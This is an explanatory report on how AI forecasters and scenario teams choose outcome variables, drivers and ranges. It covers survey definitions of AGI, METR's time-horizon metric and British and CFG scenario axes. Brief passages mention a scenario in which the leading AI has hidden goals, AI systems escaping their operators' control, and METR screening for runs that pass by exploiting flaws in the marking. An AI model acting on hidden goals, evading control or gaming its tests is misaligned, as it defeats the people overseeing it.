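# Choosing variables and plausible ranges in AI forecasts and scenarios

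## What are variables, ranges and scenarios in AI forecasting?

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, by when, and how they will affect the economy, security and daily life. Governments use it to plan budgets and laws, companies to decide how much to invest, and researchers to decide which risks to work on first. Forecasters come from economics, computer science, intelligence analysis and corporate strategy, and they produce three rather different things that are all called AI forecasting.

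A forecast is a probability or a date. On the website Metaculus, for example, volunteers predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, will arrive. Their median date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. A quantitative model is a set of equations that turns inputs into a forecast. In the researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 model, the inputs include how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training gets more efficient. The output is a probability distribution over the length of takeoff, the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability.

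A scenario is an internally consistent description of one possible future, and planners mostly use it to test a plan. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, contains five. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows after 2028 and firms keep AI under close control. In "Take-Off", the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The office does not estimate how likely either is.

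In practice the three overlap. CFG, a European think tank, points out that Shell's 2025 energy scenarios combine narratives with a model of the energy system. The word "scenario" can also mean different things. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) cites an older division of scenarios into predictive (what will happen), explorative (what can happen) and normative (how to reach a chosen target). The British scenarios are explorative.

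### Four choices

Anyone making a forecast, a model or a set of scenarios has to choose an outcome variable, the drivers that affect it, a range for each driver, and which combinations of driver values to examine.

| Choice | Forecast | Model | Scenario set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome variable | The event in the question, with written rules for deciding whether it happened | The quantity that the equations produce, such as the length of takeoff | The state of the world in a given year |
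| Drivers | Often only in the forecaster's head | Inputs with numerical values (parameters) | Critical uncertainties: drivers that the team rates as both highly important and highly uncertain |
| Range | The spread of probabilities or dates | A low and a high value, or a distribution, for each input | Two or more contrasting states for each driver |
| Combinations | All at once, by informal weighing | Many runs with different inputs | A handful that are coherent and differ usefully |

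Suppose a labour ministry is writing its plan for AI in 2030. Its outcome variable is the number of office workers who will lose their jobs to AI by then. Its small team can follow only three variables, so it has to leave out most of the candidates.

### The drivers that recur

Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. According to Sarma and colleagues, the compute used to train the most advanced models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that developers get from each unit of compute. It may matter more than hardware, but it is harder to forecast, partly because companies keep some of their techniques secret. Data is the text, code, images and other records that models learn from. It is unclear whether developers will run short of good data, particularly for specialised work, or can generate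 enough of their own.

By 2025 Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were together spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. This spending is weak independent evidence for their predictions, even though it looks like an informed bet, because the firms that spend the most are often the ones that predict the fastest progress.

Automation of AI research is the extent to which AI systems do the work of developing AI. As these systems improve, they do more of the research, which brings the next improvement sooner. In Davidson's model, assumptions about the speed of this automation largely determine whether takeoff looks gradual or abrupt.

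Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability into firms, government and daily life. The precedents are far apart. American manufacturing took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. (Signing up is much easier than reorganising a factory, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.)

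Government action includes regulation, subsidies, export controls and agreements between states, and it can speed up or slow down any of the other drivers. A government chooses its own policy, so it does not need to forecast it. The Government Office for Science therefore leaves new British policy out of all five scenarios, so that departments can use them to test their own policies.

### How the choice changes the plan

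Suppose the ministry's team picks compute, algorithmic efficiency and automation of AI research. All three affect how soon capable systems will exist, but they don't show whether an insurance company will let such a system settle claims without a person checking.

The team would miss the difference between two of the British scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy". Both have the same capability trajectory, in which AI can automate most tasks that a remote worker could perform. In "Augmented Growth" people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in "Transformation Economy" firms take people out of most tasks and a large proportion of cognitive workers lose their jobs by 2030. The three technical drivers could look much the same in both scenarios, and the ministry would have no way of knowing which one it was in.

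If the team keeps one measure of capability and uses its other two variables for diffusion and government action, it can tell the two apart. The ministry can then make a conditional plan, expanding retraining now and having income support ready in case firms start handing whole jobs to AI. However, it would get a later warning of any sudden acceleration, because nobody there would still be tracking research automation.

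The range can change the plan just as much. Say the team measures capability by the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. Sarma and colleagues give a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The Government Office for Science reports a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which works out at a doubling roughly every three months. Carried forward for two years from 12 hours, the two rates give:

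- 12 × 2^(24/7) ≈ 129 hours, or a little over three working weeks
- 12 × 2^(24/3) = 3,072 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work

A team that used only the slower rate would plan for workers who supervise AI through short projects. If its range also included the faster rate, it would have to consider whole roles disappearing before 2030. Neither rate is a forecast of job losses, because the measure is based on software tasks and a system that fails half the time is too unreliable for work such as running a payroll.

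Britain's Department of Health and Social Care deliberately narrowed its range when it adapted the five scenarios. It treated high AI capability as a baseline because it saw the strategic question for health and care as how the country deploys and governs advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. It kept three scenarios and dropped "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", the two in which progress slows. That is defensible for a department that wants to find out where its system would break. The same cut would do more harm at the labour ministry. In "Slow Burn", job losses fall mainly on junior staff, who often take large pay cuts when they change careers. A ministry that had dropped this scenario might build an expensive scheme for mass unemployment and have little to offer these workers.

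Even the full British range leaves out a stall in progress, since its lowest capability score still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. Sarma and colleagues consider a real stall plausible, through a technical plateau, tighter credit or a public backlash, but they do not develop that scenario in detail, so planners who worry about stagnation will have to write their own.

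Three variables with a high and a low state each give 2³ = 8 combinations, which a small team can discuss in an afternoon. All seven drivers with three states each would give 3⁷ = 2,187. Scenario teams often shorten such lists by morphological analysis, which means removing the inconsistent combinations. They then look for interactions between variables in the remaining combinations. For example, fast capability growth leaves the ministry years to prepare if diffusion is slow, but may leave it only months if diffusion is fast.

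### Scenario planning

Planners were writing scenarios long before AI was a concern. Barnett and colleagues trace the method to the 1950s and to work on military planning, public policy and business strategy. Its best-known user is the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where Pierre Wack and Edward Newland developed it in the early 1970s.

Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes how scenario planning began at Shell. In 1970, planners at Shell's French company tried out the American strategist Herman Kahn's approach on France. They chose two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would keep or drop the rules that favoured national oil companies. Combining these gave four scenarios. This two-axis grid is still a common way to start.

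Wack was not satisfied with it, because he found that combining obvious uncertainties led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". He found it more helpful to separate the uncertain from the predetermined, meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, the river will rise in the towns downstream within days. For the labour ministry, a nearly finished data centre is predetermined, but how employers will use it is uncertain.

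In September 1972, Shell's planners showed top management a family of scenarios in which oil supply was disrupted in 1975. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973. The planners also described the future that many managers were implicitly counting on, and listed the miracles it would need. One was that exploration would succeed everywhere at once. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30 per cent for each oil province. If four such provinces were independent, the chance of success in all four would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent.

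Wack is describing his own success, which calls for some caution, but he acknowledges that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. He concluded that a scenario is of little use until it changes how managers picture the world, and accuracy alone will not do that.

### Forecasting tournaments

The other tradition grew out of the complaint that hardly anyone checks how accurate forecasts turn out to be. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, so a forecaster who uses the phrase is very hard to prove wrong. In 2005 Tetlock, a psychologist, had published a study of about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models.

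From 2011 the research agency of the US intelligence community, IARPA, ran tournaments among five university teams. One question, which *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reproduces, asked who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. IARPA graded the answers with the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no event is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time.

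The Good Judgment Project, whose members included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Its best methods for pooling forecasts gave the correct outcome a probability above 50 per cent in 86.2 per cent of daily forecasts. They beat the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone and untrained, by 60 per cent. Better statistical pooling accounted for more of the gain than training or teamwork did. The project also moved its top 2 per cent of forecasters into elite teams of "superforecasters", and their advantage lasted from one year to the next.

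Sarma and colleagues suggest that success on short-term questions may not carry over to distant, unprecedented events. They point to a later tournament on existential risks, in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured debate.

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure. It argues that scenarios alone don't indicate which future is likelier, while forecasts give precise answers to questions that are too narrow to be much use on their own. Planners therefore write the scenarios first, break them down into drivers and observable signals, and turn the signals into questions that forecasters can answer and that can later be checked against events. The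 probabilities then go back into the scenarios, although planners disagree on whether a scenario needs a probability at all.

The labour ministry could keep "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" as its two scenarios and ask forecasters how likely it is that a tenth of large insurers will settle claims without human review by the end of 2028. If forecasters put the probability at 60 per cent rather than 15, the ministry would have good reason to start work on income support a year early.

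## What outcome should be forecast, and how much does its definition matter?

The outcome variable needs to be defined first, because the drivers and their ranges depend on it. Its definition can also change a forecast more than a year of new evidence does. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better than people, and when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The combined answers reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Sarma and colleagues note that a similar survey a year earlier had given 2060 and 2164. The date for tasks thus moved by 13 years over a year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The gap between the tasks and occupations dates in the 2023 survey was 69 years.

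In war games held in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### The main definitions

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the usual target in expert surveys. Grace and colleagues define it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much lower standard. A date for HLMI therefore means little without the definition respondents saw. Another possible target is full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

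Expert-dominating AI has to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. This standard is stricter than matching a typical worker, but it doesn't cover physical work.

Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, described it in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. AI could have this effect even if no single system matches people at everything. If such systems do exist, laws or costs could still prevent the effect by keeping firms from using them.

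Metaculus needs questions that can eventually be resolved, so its resolution criteria list tests that a system must pass. It has a weaker and a stronger version of AGI, and some of its criteria include robotics. Sarma and colleagues think that any such list makes the definition of AGI narrower and easier to meet, which probably makes Metaculus forecasts earlier than those from surveys.

Other groups define the target by a single job. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecasts when AI will reach the level of a "Superhuman AI Researcher". At roughly this point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

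| Outcome | What counts | A published forecast |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50 per cent by 2047 (Grace's survey, 2023) |
| Full automation of labour | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 50 per cent by 2116 (same survey) |
| Metaculus's AGI | A system passes the tests in the question | Median of about 2033 (early 2026) |
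| Expert-dominating AI | AI matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human team | Likely in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) |

These forecasts were made up to three years apart, so the differences in the table reflect both how people defined the outcome and what they knew at the time.

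Another way to define AGI is with a score. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues split human cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and adapted psychological tests for each. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with severe gaps in long-term memory. Forecasters can use such a score to track progress before any system reaches the target, although the total depends on how much weight each domain gets.

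### What the survey of AI authors measured

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The survey asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of the outcome, while others gave a probability for each of several fixed years. The team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average curve crosses 50 per cent, not the date that the middle respondent picked.

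The question's format affects forecasts on its own, since people given fixed years tended to forecast later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such effects move forecasts by 10 to 15 years within a single definition, about as much as the whole change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The 69-year gap between tasks and occupations is harder to explain. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should soon be able to do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. However, Grace and colleagues told respondents in both questions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so deployment should not have affected their answers. Perhaps respondents imagine something small and separable when they read "task", and a surgeon or a head teacher when they read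 "occupation". Until someone establishes the reason, it would be a mistake to quote either date without the other.

The gap is much smaller at the early end, where the survey's 10 per cent dates were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. For a planner who mainly wants to avoid an early surprise, the choice of definition shifts the date by ten years rather than 69.

All of these answers are now three years old. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its standing panel of AI experts. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That forecast describes AI's effect on society, so it can't be converted into a new date for HLMI.

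The 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues is easier to compare with the survey. They give AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of beating top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, while the survey put even odds on HLMI almost two decades later. Their target is easier because it leaves out physical work, and they had seen three more years of progress than the survey's respondents. These two factors probably don't explain the whole difference. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on the definition. Forecasters who share a definition will still disagree, but readers can then see by how much.

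### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts of "AGI" often run together:

- **Capability exists.** Some AI system can do the thing for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment.** Firms and other users have built the capability into widely used products or workflows.
- **Transformation.** The capability begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

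Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third. Suppose a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both can be right if it takes 15 years to get from a working system to a changed labour market. They disagree only if the computer scientist also expects that lag to be short. The length of the lag is one of the main disputes among forecasters.

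The labour ministry's outcome, office jobs lost to AI by 2030, belongs to the third stage. If the ministry treated a first-stage date as the date of mass redundancy, it could be wrong by a decade or more. A cyber-security agency, by contrast, has to watch the first stage, because an AI system that finds serious software flaws can do damage before it is on sale and long before it meets any definition of AGI.

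Each stage is hard to observe. A company may keep its best system private, and laboratory tests may not show whether a system has the broad abilities that people worry about most. Job statistics are public, but by the time they change, the ministry has lost its chance to prepare. Some frameworks instead use an input that is easier to measure, such as training compute. But the same amount of compute can produce very different capabilities, and a company can deliberately stay just below a threshold.

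### How METR computes a time horizon

Forecasters therefore use proxies, which they can measure now and hope will move with the outcome. The best known is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation.

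METR starts with tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of them as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. METR then runs each AI system six times on every task and checks for runs in which the system passed by exploiting a flaw in the marking.

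The next step is to fit a curve for the chance of success against the length of the task. In its simplest form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a human expert, H is the 50 per cent time horizon and β is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half. For the 80 per cent horizon, setting p to 0.8 gives t = H × (1/4)^(1/β). If β were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would have an 80 per cent horizon of only 3 hours. A forecaster who cares about reliable work should say which of the two is the outcome.

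The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is the time a person would need for the task, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

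The professionals used as the human comparison in METR's tests had little background on the project, so a 2-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for someone who has known the code for years.

Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits a trend. An exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR has not used an S-shaped curve because the data show no sign of slowing, so they can't show where the curve would level off. Tiny changes in the early points would give very different ceilings. A forecaster still has to consider whether there is a ceiling.

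### Why benchmarks saturate

A benchmark saturates when the best systems solve nearly all of its problems. Two systems that score 97 and 98 per cent may differ greatly in ability, but the test has no questions hard enough to show it. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Developers also train towards well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data, so a score can rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

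METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but the available tasks still limit what it can measure. The time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to one half, and METR needs tasks well beyond that length to estimate it. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

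In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take humans 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. Long tasks are hard to add because each one requires expensive professionals to work for days, and some of those professionals fail.

A few weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact figure literally and wrote that the benchmark was nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

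### From 12 hours to 27

In November 2026 METR published a new set of results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report public models with horizons of up to 27 hours. It is tempting to work out the speed of progress from the two headline figures. Going from 12 to 27 hours takes log₂(27/12) ≈ 1.17 doublings, and nine months passed between February and November, so the doubling time would be

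9 / 1.17 ≈ 7.7 months

That looks like a return to the slow trend of 2019 to 2025. But Kinniment and colleagues give a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, 12 hours would have doubled 2.5 times in nine months, to about 68 hours.

The two horizons come from different tests, and the 27-hour figure is for new, harder tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection. A model can get a shorter horizon on a harder collection without having become any worse. METR had already said that its smaller change in January slightly altered "the quantity being estimated".

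Estimating a growth rate requires testing old and new models on the same tasks. If progress had followed the 3.6-month trend exactly, the best model of February would have had a horizon of 27 / 2^2.5 ≈ 4.8 hours on the November tasks, not 12. The wide interval around the February figure makes the two-point calculation even less reliable. The doubling time is 3.8 months if calculated from the interval's lower end, 5.3 hours, but if the February horizon was at the upper end, 66 hours, the horizon would have shrunk by November.

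Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty within a single collection of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with item-response theory, a method from exam design that estimates question difficulty and candidate ability together. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

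This matters for the three-month doubling time in the first section, which came from a rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours. Nearly three of the roughly 7.5 doublings in that rise lie between 4 and 30 minutes. Some of the apparent speed may come from doublings being easier in that range. A ministry that extends the fast rate for another two years should know that no similarly easy range has been found at the long end of the scale.

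Estimated trends seem more robust than estimated levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

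### From the proxy back to the outcome

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear marking rules, while most office work involves other people and results that are hard to score. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In one task in the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful.

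Other comparisons give similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its own capability index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style time horizons with horizons based on data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. The METR-style figures are extrapolated from Epoch's index, so the exact ratios deserve little trust. A gap of this size would still matter a great deal to anyone using METR's chart to forecast job losses.

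The labour ministry should therefore keep job losses as its outcome and use the time horizon as an early signal, defined in a way that someone can check. "Will AI reach a 100-hour time horizon by the end of 2027?" is a poor question, because METR may change its tasks again, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published figures. The question should specify the set of tasks, the reliability level, and which figure counts after a correction. A safer question is whether the best public model at the end of 2027 will have at least ten times the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, with both measured on the same tasks. That question could still be answered if METR changed its tasks, provided it can still run the old model.

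## How do scenario teams cut a long list of drivers to a few?

The labour ministry's outcome is office jobs lost to AI by 2030, and its team can follow three drivers. Dozens of things could affect the outcome, from the price of chips to employment law. To shorten such a list, scenario teams usually gather candidates, score them for importance and uncertainty, merge those that overlap, and check where each one sits in the chain of cause and effect. Teams disagree most about the last step. One team discarded job loss at that step, and shortly afterwards another used it as an axis for its scenarios.

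### Gathering and scoring

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the British government's manual for policy teams, describes a workshop for narrowing down drivers. Six or more people spend about two hours on it. They list drivers of change under six headings (political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental), which keeps a group of engineers, for example, from listing only technology. Each entry should include a direction, so "sustained economic growth in China" is better than "the economy".

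The participants then place each driver on a chart according to how much it matters for the policy and how certain its outcome is. For the labour ministry, the retirement of older office workers is important and fairly certain, so the ministry should plan for it now. Whether insurers will let AI settle claims unchecked is important and uncertain, which makes it a critical uncertainty to use in the scenarios. The outcome for warehouse robots is uncertain but matters less for office jobs, so the team only monitors it. The team can ignore the machine learning in online maps, which is certain to remain in use and makes little difference.

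Importance depends on the decision. If the ministry's outcome covered all jobs, the warehouse robots would move up the chart. Uncertainty is harder to score than it looks, because a group can be uncertain when none of its members are. Suppose half the room is sure that insurers will hand over claims by 2030 and the other half is sure they won't. A facilitator who asks everyone how confident they are, and averages the answers, will file the question under "certain". (Forecasters have a more formal way of scoring questions, by their value of information.)

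Drivers in the "certain" column also need a date showing how long they are expected to hold. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the Government Office for Science's first set, treated several drivers as background to every scenario, including that a few companies would probably stay at or near the frontier of AI. Yet it also listed ownership of AI as a critical uncertainty, with start-ups and open-source developers flourishing at one end of that axis. These two treatments are consistent only because the office expected a few large firms to dominate for the next few years and saw more room for change after that.

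A team can also start from what others have written. *AI Clarity*, a 2024 research agenda from Convergence Analysis, proposes collecting published AI scenarios, picking out the features on which they differ, and combining those features in new ways. The group calls these features strategic parameters, meaning that they determine which policies are needed and which would work. Examples are the time left until transformative AI and the speed of takeoff. The same parameter can be fixed for one actor and a choice for another. For example, a start-up has to accept an international safety standard that a government can help negotiate.

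Reading widely turns up drivers that nobody in a workshop would have thought of, but it also passes on the gaps in the earlier work. Convergence Analysis concentrates on threats to humanity's survival, and a ministry that built its list from scenarios about those threats might never come across claims handling.

### Merging what overlaps: the British case

The Government Office for Science used desk research and expert workshops to identify "sub-uncertainties" for its first set of scenarios. It reports 27, though its table lists 29. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. It then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030. More than 70 people from universities, industry and government contributed.

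Clustering saves effort, but it can group drivers that change independently. The second axis ran from "controlled access", where chips and data were scarce and large companies owned most AI, to "open access", where chips and data were plentiful and small developers thrived. It therefore could not represent a world where AI was open but chips were scarce. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science moved constraints into capability because it considered the two more directly connected.

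The change made possible one of the new scenarios, "Open Frontier", in which conflict cuts the supply of chips, progress slows, and developers who publish their models catch up with the leaders. The office points out that costly hardware could instead leave the field to the richest companies. A driver that can push access either way shouldn't be part of the definition of access.

Chips limit the use of AI as well as its development, so a team that infers constraints only from the capability score would miss some of them. In "Augmented Growth", for example, AI is highly capable, but a shortage of computing power still forces firms to ration it.

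The other change concerned jobs. The 2023 list had no separate entry for job losses. They came up only in the description of "level and distribution of use", which asked, among much else, how AI would affect the jobs people do. After comments from peer reviewers, the office made labour displacement a sixth critical uncertainty, so as not to confuse how widely firms use AI with what that does to employment. A firm that gives each of its accountants an AI assistant is a heavy user, and so is a firm that dismisses them all. The scores in the 2026 scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 5, show the difference:

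| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The scenarios "Augmented Growth" and "Take-Off" have the same adoption score, but labour displacement is 2 in one and 5 in the other. The two drivers are still connected, because the Government Office for Science regards high adoption as necessary, but not sufficient, for large job losses. When it turned an older scenario, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", into "Transformation Economy", it raised adoption from 3 to 5 because so many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became widespread. Job losses can still vary widely when adoption is high, which is enough to justify a separate axis for labour displacement.

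Other axes still combine separate drivers. The security axis, for example, covers both AI systems that escape their operators' control and criminals who use AI as intended. In "Take-Off", security gets the lowest possible score, mainly because the leading system has hidden goals, even though it strongly resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. A cyber-security agency would need to score the two risks separately before it could use the result.

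### Checking the causal chain: the CFG case

CFG, short for the Centre for Future Generations, built its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 candidates that it judged relevant to decisions. A candidate qualified if a change in it could alter high-stakes choices, for example by redirecting billions in AI investment or reshaping international agreements. CFG then applied a second test, causal independence. It discarded "upstream" drivers, which matter mainly through their effect on something else on the list, and "downstream" ones, which mainly follow from the rest. Nine core parameters survived. (The published tables contain 22 candidates in all, so three are missing.)

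CFG turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no condition, most with a numerical threshold. AI research counts as automated when AI could speed up the whole process at least threefold, even if nobody uses it that way. A multilateral safety agreement counts only if it is binding and includes at least 20 countries or regions, among them the United States, the European Union and China. There is a clear front-runner if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

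Such thresholds make it much easier to tell whether two people are talking about the same thing, but some are harder to check than others. "Scalable alignment", for example, requires a known method that reliably gives AI systems their developer's goals, even when the systems are too capable for people to judge their work. This threshold has no number, and it is not obvious how anyone would establish that the method works.

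Thresholds can also lose their meaning over time. CFG counts an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, as "powerful" if its training took more than 10²⁷ calculations. CFG estimates that the largest training run of 2024 took 4.6 × 10²⁶, so the threshold was only about 2.2 times the existing record. Its scenarios assume that the largest run initially grows by 2.5 to 3.5 times a year, so it would pass the threshold within twelve months. CFG's upper bound for 2030 is 10²⁹, so an open model could count as powerful that year with a hundredth of the leader's training compute. A limit on how many months open models lag behind the best closed ones would stay meaningful for longer.

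### Where the two lists differ

Nine parameters against six looks like a large difference, but most of it comes from how finely each team divided the same themes.

| Theme | Government Office for Science, 2026 | CFG |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Capability | Economically useful agents; automated AI research |
| Who controls it | Distribution and model access | Clear front-runner; narrow US lead over China; powerful open-weight models |
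| Whether it is safe | Security | Scalable alignment; guardrails against misuse |
| Relations between states | Global cooperation | US-China rivalry; multilateral safety agreement |
| How widely people use it | Adoption | Discarded as downstream |
| What happens to jobs | Labour displacement | Discarded as downstream |

All nine of CFG's parameters fit into four of the British six. The real disagreement is about adoption and jobs.

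CFG defined job loss as AI raising American unemployment by at least 5 percentage points. It discarded this parameter, reasoning that job loss depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are, which the parameter for automated AI research partly captures. The contrast between "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" suggests otherwise, although a team's scores can't prove that both futures are possible. The Government Office for Science also cites evidence that firms use only a fraction of what AI could already do for them, and that laws and customers' preference for dealing with people hold automation back, none of which depends on whether AI can do AI research.

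CFG had a better case for dropping its measure of uptake, which was whether one billion people use AI every week. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so nearly every plausible future would meet the condition and it would help little in telling them apart.

Whether job loss belongs on the list also depends on the outcome being studied. For the labour ministry, job loss is the outcome, so it can't also be a driver. The ministry needs to track what turns AI adoption into redundancies, such as whether firms use AI to assist staff or to replace them. Britain's health department made a similar choice when it adapted the 2026 scenarios. It listed no axis for labour displacement and examined the workforce as one of the things AI would affect.

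### What happens when drivers feed back on each other

The causal test works well when causes form a single chain. If chips affected job losses only through AI capability, and nothing else affected job losses, a team that knew the capability level would learn nothing more from chip supply and could drop it. In practice, chips also affect job losses in another way, because cheaper chips make AI cheaper to run, which encourages firms to adopt it. A global recession, another candidate that CFG discarded as upstream, would slow AI investment and also destroy office jobs directly. A ministry that did not track it might blame AI for redundancies that would have happened anyway.

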